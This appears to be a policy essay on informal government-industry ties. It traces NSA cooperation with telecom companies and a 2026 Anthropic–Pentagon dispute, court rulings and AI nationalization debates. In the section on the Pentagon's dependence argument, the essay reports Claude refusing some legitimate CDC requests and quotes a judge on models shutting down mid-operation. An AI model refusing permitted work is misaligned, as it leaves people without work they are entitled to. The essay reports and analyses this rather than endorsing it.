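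The Army is also widening its recruitment. It has cut the time it takes to bring in a specialist officer from more than 18 months to about six, and it is commissioning younger engineers with three to five years' experience as lieutenants and captains. Engineers at that level rarely influence company policy, but they may do more practical work for the Army than a famous executive who serves 14 days a year.

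A chief executive would be a more powerful contact than anyone in Detachment 201, because he can usually commit his company to something without asking a superior. But founders tend to have most of their wealth in one company, so the conflict-of-interest law would bar them from any Navy business that affected it. A founder could agree to give the Navy early access to a model only in his civilian job, and his board could overrule or replace him.

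## Informal cooperation between US intelligence agencies and telecommunications companies since 1945

Since the Second World War, telecommunications companies have repeatedly given intelligence agencies their customers' messages without a court order, and official investigators later described how the agencies persuaded them. The Army and Navy programs are too new to show what informal cooperation can achieve over decades, but this history is long enough to do so.

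### Project SHAMROCK, 1945 to 1975

Wartime censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. That access was due to end with the war, so in August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask three telegraph companies to keep providing it voluntarily. The fullest account of the program, codenamed SHAMROCK, comes from the Church Committee, which was led by Senator Frank Church and investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

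An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused" to help the Army. Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives then went back to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one holding out. ITT's president agreed, on much the same condition as Western Union. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

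The Communications Act of 1934 prohibited anyone who handled a telegram from disclosing it, and the companies' lawyers all advised the executives not to take part. The executives were apparently prepared to ignore this advice if the attorney general would protect them. The Church Committee found no record that he promised this protection, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

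The companies kept asking for protection from prosecution. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, assured ITT and RCA that the government would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 he tried to get Congress to legalize the program. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed session and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the government did not want a public debate, and the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, apparently for the last time.

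SHAMROCK is strong evidence that informal pressure can substitute for formal powers. ITT first refused and then agreed to cooperate, and the surviving records contain no threat to punish it. The government's power to prosecute still mattered, because the executives wanted a promise that they would not be prosecuted.

After 1949 the program continued largely out of habit. Mid-level managers inherited it and assumed that someone had checked it. The NSA took over in 1952, and the employee who managed the program until 1970 met company officials only twice. Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known about it. The cooperation was so routine that it did not depend on the kind of personal connections a retired general brings to a board.

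Cooperation also placed very little burden on the companies. In the 1960s RCA and ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape, and NSA couriers borrowed the tapes, copied them and returned them the same day. From 1966 to 1973 the couriers copied the tapes in a Manhattan office that the CIA had rented for them, disguised as a television tape business. The companies and the NSA denied that the companies received payment or favors.

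RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only some of its foreign messages. The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the program's last two or three years. Once the telegrams came on magnetic tape, the agency's computers could search them by name, including the names of Americans on its "watch lists", some of whom had protested against the Vietnam War. The companies' executives thought the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence and never asked what else it took, and they had no written agreement that could have limited its use of the telegrams.

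A single manager's questions could disrupt the NSA's arrangement with Western Union's international business. One executive recalled finding the agency's microfilm machine in the transmission room in about 1965 and demanding a written request, after which the agency simply removed the machine. NSA documents record a similar discovery by a different executive in 1968 but don't mention the machine being removed. In 1972 company officials discovered the arrangement again and ended it.

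Defense Secretary James Schlesinger shut down what remained of SHAMROCK on May 15, 1975. The NSA explained that the telegrams had lost much of their intelligence value and that the risk of exposure had grown. Newspapers published parts of the story that summer, after the shutdown, so the program may have ended partly because officials feared exposure.

Snider's *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* reports that the committee's own investigator argued against naming the companies. He thought they had acted out of patriotism, and that public embarrassment and lawsuits would discourage other companies from helping. President Ford's attorney general made a similar appeal. The committee named them anyway in November 1975, and lawsuits followed. The committee's findings also led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a special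 court to approve surveillance orders. According to Snider, cooperation continued, but lawyers became more involved and officials began to put agreements in writing.

### Voluntary requests after September 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect certain international calls and emails, along with large quantities of call records, without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Much of what is publicly known about the telecommunications companies' role comes from a March 2009 draft report by the NSA inspector general's office, which leaked in 2013. The report identifies the companies only by letters.

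Two of the telecommunications companies had contacted the NSA soon after the September 11 attacks to ask, "what can we do to help?" After President Bush signed the authorization, NSA staff who already worked with three companies approached officials there with top-level clearances and told them that taking part was voluntary. All three companies agreed within days, and together they gave the agency access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States.

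The NSA did less well with the other companies it approached.

| Company | Request letters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | Agreed in October 2001 |
| B | 44 | Agreed in October 2001 |
| C | 46 | Agreed in October 2001; asked in 2003 for an order to comply |
| D | 11 | Gave a small amount of help, ending in November 2003 |
| E | 2 | Chief executive agreed in 2002; general counsel later decided against it |
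| F | None | Stayed out because of concerns about liability |
| G | None | Wanted advice from outside lawyers, so the NSA dropped the request |

The three companies that agreed at once already worked with the NSA and had staff with security clearances whom it could talk to. At Company D, nobody had the clearance needed to store the NSA's letters, so the agency kept them. The clearances seem to have helped, although the NSA had probably already built its closest relationships with the most willing companies.

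Company F is the nearest parallel to a lab with a former official on its board, because it brought a former NSA lawyer to its meeting with the agency as independent counsel. It asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the program was legal. NSA staff heard in December 2002 that the company's chief executive had agreed to help, but the company did not take part. The inspector general did not record what the former NSA lawyer advised, but someone who knows an agency well may also be good at recognizing the legal risk in its requests.

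Even a company that was willing to help could later want a formal order to do so. In June 2003 Company C, which had been helping for more than a year and a half, asked for the attorney general's written opinion and a directive to comply. He sent both that August.

### Qwest and the disputed contracts

The best-known refusal came from the telephone company Qwest. In April 2007 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, of insider trading. Nacchio argued that when he sold his shares he had expected valuable government contracts. He said the government withheld them because he had turned down an NSA request on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) said the NSA had asked for customers' calling records. But the court papers were heavily censored, and Nakashima and Eggen's *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* referred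 only to an unidentified program that Qwest's top lawyer had considered illegal. It valued one allegedly withdrawn contract at $200 million.

Prosecutors pointed out that Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the group that won a large NSA computer contract in July 2001. Qwest was therefore probably not blacklisted completely, though its share may have been much smaller than Nacchio had hoped. The emptywheel blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) noted that prosecutors wrote their filing months before Nacchio made some of his more detailed claims, and that they did not dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's lawyer thought illegal.

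No court decided whether Nacchio's secret evidence was true. In March 2008 the federal appeals court in Denver (Tenth Circuit, 2008) held that the evidence could not have cleared him even if it was, because an executive who knows both good and bad undisclosed news must not trade on either. The judges ordered a new trial for a different reason, but the full court reversed that decision and upheld the conviction in 2009, as Business Crimes Bulletin's *En Banc Tenth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Qwest CEO* (2009) reported.

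If Nacchio was right, companies that cooperated "voluntarily" may have done so partly to keep the government's business. The evidence is too weak to show that this happened. But a company that heard his story could reasonably have worried that refusing would lose it contracts, and an AI lab with large government contracts might worry about the same thing.

### How court orders and a statute replaced the requests

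The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. The following month, the attorney general certified to Companies A, B and C that the law required no court order. But one provider told the NSA that it did not want to keep supplying call records on the president's authority alone and would prefer a court order compelling it to do so. The surveillance court issued such an order in May 2006. The NSA kept essentially the same access without a break, but fewer of its staff could see the records, and the Justice Department supervised the agency more closely.

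The NSA thus gained the power to compel a company because the company asked for a court order. A patriotic executive can more easily defend obeying a judge than helping an intelligence agency voluntarily. The order also protected the provider from its customers, some of whom were suing telephone companies by then.

The change disrupted the agency's collection of the content of calls and emails more. When the court took over in January 2007, the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000, and analysts found the paperwork unsustainable. Informal cooperation had given the NSA more freedom than the existing law did. Congress responded with a temporary law in August 2007 and then the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008.

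The 2008 act added Section 702, which let the government compel companies to help, subject to yearly review by the court. The act also protected companies that had already helped. Courts had to dismiss a lawsuit against such a company if the attorney general certified, with enough evidence, that it had received a written request stating that the program was lawful and authorized by the president. The NSA's letters had included such statements since 2001. Telegraph executives had wanted the same protection in 1947, but Forrestal could give them only a personal assurance.

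### Resistance after 2013

In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much data the NSA was still collecting through American companies. Eight large internet companies soon published an open letter calling for limits on government surveillance. The Nation's *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance—but Only When the Government Does it* criticized the letter because the companies would keep collecting the same kind of data for themselves.

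*Surveillance Intermediaries*, by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains the change. The title refers to companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold so much of the public's data that the government depends on them to carry out surveillance. They have financial and ideological reasons to resist. In his account, they can insist on formal procedures, do the minimum that the law requires and fight orders in court, as Apple did over a locked iPhone in 2016. They can also design products that make surveillance harder, or turn the public and Congress against it.

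Rozenshtein sees benefits and drawbacks in the companies' resistance. It brings Congress, the courts and other parts of the government into decisions that intelligence agencies might otherwise make alone. But a company that redesigns its product to make even lawful orders impossible to carry out has overruled elected officials on its own authority.

His account also shows how much the government had gained from the companies' goodwill. Without it, the government could still legally compel them to hand over data, but it could not easily make them keep their products convenient for investigators. Google, one of his main examples, now owns a frontier AI lab.

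### Which requests to an AI lab resemble copied telegrams

For AI labs, the closest equivalent to the telegraph companies' sharing of telegrams is early access to a finished model. A lab can easily give the NSA access, and only a few employees need to know. The lab's legal position is also better than the telegraph companies' was, because the lab would be sharing its own model rather than other people's private messages. Such an informal arrangement could plausibly last for years. Handing over users' chatbot conversations would be much riskier, since a lab that did so without an order could face the same sort of lawsuits as the telephone companies did.

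Telecommunications history is much weaker evidence on whether a government could informally direct a lab's research. Suppose officials asked a lab to spend a fifth of its computing power for six months on a model for finding flaws in foreign software. The lab would have fewer chips for paying customers, and its competitors might pull ahead. Hundreds of employees could notice the change and ask who had approved it. A three-month delay to a new model would be even harder to hide. By contrast, only two or three people at each telegraph company knew about SHAMROCK in 1946, and customers' telegrams arrived as usual.

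Informal cooperation may be less fragile than the public record suggests, because the record omits arrangements that have stayed secret. The NSA inspector general's office wrote in 2009 that the agency had relationships with more than 100 US companies, and outsiders know little about most of them. Still, of the seven companies in the office's account of the post-2001 program, four gave the NSA little or nothing, even though the agency wanted only data from them.

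## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

The NSA asked telephone companies for data that the companies could hand over quietly. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions that it had defended in public, so a refusal was much more likely than in the NSA case. But Anthropic was well connected in Washington by then. If informal ties can get a government what it wants from an unwilling lab, they should have helped the Pentagon here.

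### Anthropic's ties in January 2026

Anthropic eventually brought two lawsuits over the dispute. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of them in San Francisco, described the earlier relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic had:

- models in use at intelligence and defense agencies since 2024, including Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers that the Pentagon had used since March 2025
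- a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon granted after 18 months of vetting
- approval, since June 2025, to handle sensitive unclassified government data in the cloud
- a two-year Pentagon agreement from July 2025, worth up to $200 million
- an agreement from August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government

Anthropic also had an advisory council of former officials, which was less than five months old, and a former National Security Council official among the trustees who select members of its board. Only these personal connections are informal ties in the strict sense. The contract and the clearance are formal arrangements, but they brought Anthropic's staff into regular contact with officials, and neither let the government direct the company. OpenAI arguably had stronger personal ties, since it had a former NSA director on its board and someone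 in Detachment 201, and Anthropic had neither.

Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for the military, allowing the Pentagon to use Claude for purposes including offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce them. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered the bans a security risk before the dispute.

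### From the directive to the designation

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

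A conversation about a military operation made the dispute worse. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts that Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and nobody disputed this in Lin's court. The conversation still gave the Pentagon a reason to distrust Anthropic, although supporters of informal ties expect such conversations between industry colleagues to build trust.

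On January 9 Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position policy, directing that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

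Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

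Michael finished the memorandum justifying the designation on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract: "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and the Pentagon never invoked the Defense Production Act.

### Two statutes and two courts

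Hegseth used two laws at once, citing a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in one designation letter and part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the other. Challenges to designations under § 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as the law firm Jones Walker explained. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. No court had interpreted either law before, and the government was not known to have used either against an American company, according to Lawfare.

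| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Supply-chain security act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond; less if urgent |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
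| Outcome so far | Lin ruled it unlawful on August 27 | A panel upheld it, 2 to 1, on September 25 |

The two courts' early rulings differed. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could label an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it, as SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means.

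On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

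Lin based her August ruling mainly on the First Amendment. She found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, and that the government had not shown it would have done the same without that criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post announcing the designation. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

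She also found that Section 3252 did not apply. Congress wrote it to stop hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon had skipped required steps as well. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his letters to the committees.

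The government's account of the danger changed during the case. At first, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's technical staff testified that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government produced no evidence against this. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

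Lin gave some weight to how officials behaved afterwards. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, having briefed senior officials from several agencies before sharing the model outside the company. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials on April 17. According to news reports from around that time, the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin thought these dealings were inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its products.

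Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. In the majority's view, training Claude to do some things and refuse others can count as manipulating the product to deny its function. Anthropic's inability to reach deployed models did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need newer versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

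The majority also decided that the lack of advance notice had done no harm. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The judges accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of taking the less intrusive step of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only subversive, deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on how customers use its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

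Henderson's reading seems better. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading a future defense secretary could call that training manipulation too, along with the classifiers OpenAI runs under its Pentagon agreement. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work, but a court that accepts a "clean break" so readily is unlikely to examine those findings closely.

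The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagree about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. The February 24 meeting supports that finding, since Hegseth tied the threat to that term two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the press had been covering the disagreement since January, and a dispute over terms does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from buying Claude for unrelated work. The refusal probably caused the break, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

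On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). It also complained that it had received less protection than the courts give foreign groups the government accuses of terrorism. The case was still open in mid-November, so the Section 4713 designation remained in force.

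### The Pentagon's argument about dependence

Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The Pentagon's best argument is that a military shouldn't depend on a company whose terms could interfere with an operation.

Suppose Claude proposes 40 targets for a group of armed drones, and an officer approves them all in two minutes, or three seconds each. The Pentagon's lawyers might say that a human made the decision. Anthropic might say that nobody can judge a target in three seconds and that this is autonomous warfare. A commander bound by Anthropic's terms would have to worry about breaking them or ask the company for an exception. Michael said that on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for such exceptions. A general could reasonably find that unacceptable even if he shared Anthropic's doubts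 about autonomous weapons.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a similar argument after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The model itself might also refuse requests. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In a mild precedent in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before using it, and a deployed version does not change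 by itself. Tests could still miss a rare refusal, as they could with any lab's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque.

The argument about dependence therefore justifies keeping several suppliers, testing their models thoroughly and dropping one whose terms are too restrictive. It is a much weaker reason to bar a company that makes Army uniforms from using Claude for its payroll. Hegseth's February 27 post would have done that, and the government admitted in court that no statute authorized it.

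A military can sensibly regard a supplier as both essential and unreliable, and unreliability matters most where dependence is greatest. Lin was therefore only partly right to see a contradiction between threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Anthropic was essential, and calling the company a danger. But if Hegseth had truly suspected Anthropic of planning sabotage, forcing it to keep supplying the military would have been reckless.

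### What former officials did

Former officials publicly supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the D.C. Circuit docket lists one brief from former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers, and another from former senior national-security officials. Leon Panetta, who had led both the CIA and the Pentagon, filed a third jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon.

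The first of these briefs dates from March 12. The docket entry for the April version lists only the former service secretaries, not the retired officers. The clerk may have shortened the entry, but retired officers had reason to be careful that spring because the government was still appealing the ruling that protected Mark Kelly.

There is no public sign that Anthropic's advisory council took part. The docket does not name the individuals in each group that filed a brief, so some council members may have signed one. Members may also have phoned former colleagues, but any such calls failed to change either side's position on the two bans. Filing a brief suggests that the signers had little influence inside the Pentagon, because someone Hegseth trusted could have spoken to him instead.

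It is unclear how much the briefs influenced the judges. The D.C. Circuit accepted several of them in the same April order that refused to suspend the designation, and Anthropic later lost there. In California, Lin relied on briefs from trade associations and 38 people working in AI when she considered whether the punishment would discourage others from speaking.

### What the government gained

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier, but slowly. In early March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that fell at the start of September. On September 11 the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It was also introducing models from other developers, adapted for military use.

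The designation gave the Pentagon no control over Anthropic's models. The Pentagon could not use it to make the company lift the two bans, build something new, delay a release or choose different customers. Anthropic released Mythos a month later on terms it set itself, and in June the government had to use export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Most of the financial pressure on Anthropic came from the government's power over other companies. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Over 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's injunction then limited the damage. An official who could only threaten to cancel the contract would have had far less leverage,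 and a former official on an advisory council had none.

Anthropic refused even though it had ties to the government and faced explicit threats to use formal powers. The refusal is evidence against the idea that well-connected advisers will persuade a lab to comply when it matters. However, a single case can't show how often ties work, and this request was unusually hard to accept because the company said that dropping the bans would "erode the very purpose" of its founding. The refusal also shows that threatening to use a legally doubtful power may not be enough, despite what Baker wrote about leverage under the Defense Production Act.

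OpenAI may have reached an agreement because it accepted the Pentagon's wording with some limits attached, which Anthropic would not do. This explanation is simpler than crediting OpenAI's better ties through Nakasone and, at the time, Weil. There is no evidence that either man arranged the compromise.

### Whether the ties kept cooperation alive

A defender of informal ties could say that this account treats the dispute as a single yes-or-no decision, even though the relationship survived it well. Amodei and Michael were still exchanging drafts after Hegseth had announced the designation, and Amodei was discussing Mythos at the White House within seven weeks of Trump's order. The NSA, a Pentagon agency, was reportedly starting to use a new Anthropic model while the Pentagon's lawyers defended the designation in court. On this view, informal ties are useful because they stop a quarrel over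 one contract from ending all cooperation.

Some of this is probably right. Anthropic already had a facility clearance and staff who knew how agencies buy and test software, so it could brief officials on Mythos faster than a company new to government work could. People who had worked together for two years also had reason to stay polite, and Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

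But nearly all of this has other explanations. Michael and Amodei were the official negotiators and would have been emailing each other anyway. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, some agencies and contractors kept using Claude in April because the administration was obeying Lin's injunction. And Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the NSA would have wanted it from almost any American company. Anthropic also gave national-security customers some of its help for free.

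A lab with a model as capable as Mythos but no connections in Washington would provide a clearer test. No such lab exists, so nobody can say how much more slowly its talks would have gone. In the ruling, Lin places only Anthropic's executives and serving officials in the negotiations and the February meeting, and does not credit any former official with restarting the talks.

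## The argument that informal ties make nationalization unnecessary

A supporter of informal ties can accept that Anthropic defied the Pentagon despite its connections and still think that public ownership would be a mistake. Most of what a government wants from a lab is less contentious than autonomous weapons, and the two sides usually cooperate. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

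1. The state needs only a limited number of things from frontier AI, and officials can list them.
2. Informal ties meet those needs while the state and the labs want the same things.
3. The state and the labs will keep wanting the same things as AI becomes more capable.
4. Where they disagree, ties backed by legal powers that the state has not used will be enough.
5. Nationalization would cost more, because the state would have to compensate the owners, would lose staff and would slow the work down.

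If the government's and the labs' interests stay aligned, the government never has to use its legal powers, and informal ties can replace them. The unused powers are a fallback for times when those interests conflict. The claim that nationalization is costly matters because a government that could manage with informal ties might still prefer to own the labs if ownership were cheap.

Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke come closest in their 2024 essay on soft nationalization. They expect the US government to meet its security needs in nearly all scenarios by combining policy tools, and to take over the labs only as a last resort. They list 13 types of tool, including limits on a lab's customers, control over how it uses computing power, mandatory cybersecurity rules and government shareholdings. Nearly all of these are formal powers. Their forecast therefore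 supports the view that the state can avoid nationalizing the labs, but gives little reason to think that informal ties, such as a retired general on a lab's board, would make nationalization unnecessary.

Wong and Shroff's April 2026 article in The Atlantic, *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, draws on about a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars. According to a summary by Claw Times, they concluded that full seizure of the labs is "in all likelihood not going to happen" but that soft nationalization is already under way. Their evidence includes the government's stake in Intel, the Army's recruitment of technology executives and Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board. The first two were government decisions, but OpenAI chose Nakasone, so counting his seat as a form of nationalization assumes that he gives the government some control over the company.

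### Whether the state's needs fit on a list

The government's security needs might fit on a list of six items, from knowing what a lab has built to deciding who gets access. Cheng and Katzke think the government wants even less. In their view, officials care mostly about hacking, weapons and keeping technology from China, and could leave most commercial uses of AI alone.

What the government wants from labs keeps changing, though. In June 2026 it offered to help labs choose which companies get early access to models that are very good at hacking. Officials could hardly have wanted that before such models existed. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained in 1986 that no contract can cover every situation, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out. Ownership is therefore worth most to a government that can't predict what it will want, which is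 probably true of any government dealing with frontier AI.

Other people have goals for the labs that have little to do with security, and having a former NSA director on OpenAI's board does not advance them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a takeover if investors decide that the companies can't make enough money. Congress would oversee the research, as it does for national laboratories. Advertisers could not pay to have the models promote their brands, and the models would be trained only on properly licensed data. The public labs would also stop duplicating each other's enormous training runs.

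Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has a different reason. He told Wong and Shroff that some kind of nationalization could become "potentially imperative" if AI displaced much of the workforce and a handful of companies ran most of the economy. Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the labs' closeness to the security agencies is itself a reason to seize them. He wants the American left to expropriate a dangerous enterprise that is "embedding itself within the Security State." On his view, informal ties such as a lab's appointment of a former general strengthen the case for nationalization.

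### Early access under the June executive order

In 2026 officials built or discussed several arrangements more elaborate than personal ties, which they would have had little reason to do if those ties gave them what they needed from willing labs. They also rejected a tie that was available to them. Claw Times relays a Washington Post report that the White House forced the AI researcher Collin Burns out of a Commerce Department job within days of the appointment, apparently because of Burns's background at Anthropic.

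Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA director then decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on would qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

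The benchmark measures only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. A lab could still offer such a model to government scientists under another arrangement.

The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Their interests align almost completely here, since neither OpenAI nor the NSA wants criminals to shut down a hospital, yet the government still needed an organization to do the work. A former official can introduce a lab to the right person at the NSA, but sorting and checking thousands of flaws and sending out repairs takes a staff.

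The early-access scheme has similar advantages over personal contacts. Every developer gets the same offer, including labs with no ties to national-security officials, and new officials can use the scheme without knowing anyone at the labs. The order specifies who decides which models qualify, and it calls for rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.

A defender of informal ties could rightly say that the scheme is voluntary, so it shows the government can get what it needs without taking over a lab, which counts against nationalization. But the scheme works through an official procedure backed by an agency rather than through informal ties, and it would work in much the same way if Nakasone had never joined OpenAI's board.

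### The unpublished review framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. On August 4 the White House presented a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and they agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. What outsiders know about it therefore comes from leaks.

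The framework reportedly applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers hand over a model for up to 30 days when it is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several parts of the administration review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, while the lab's employees have only limited access.

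This last condition could set a lab back. Suppose its newest model is three months ahead of any competitor's and its engineers use the model every day to build the next one. If they lose access for a 30-day review, the lab loses about a third of its lead. A lab might accept that once to please the government. It would be less willing if a competitor skipped the review, which a voluntary system allows any competitor to do.

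The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Informal ties don't give the US government influence over Alibaba or DeepSeek, and it can't nationalize companies in China, so this gap is about equally a problem for every approach.

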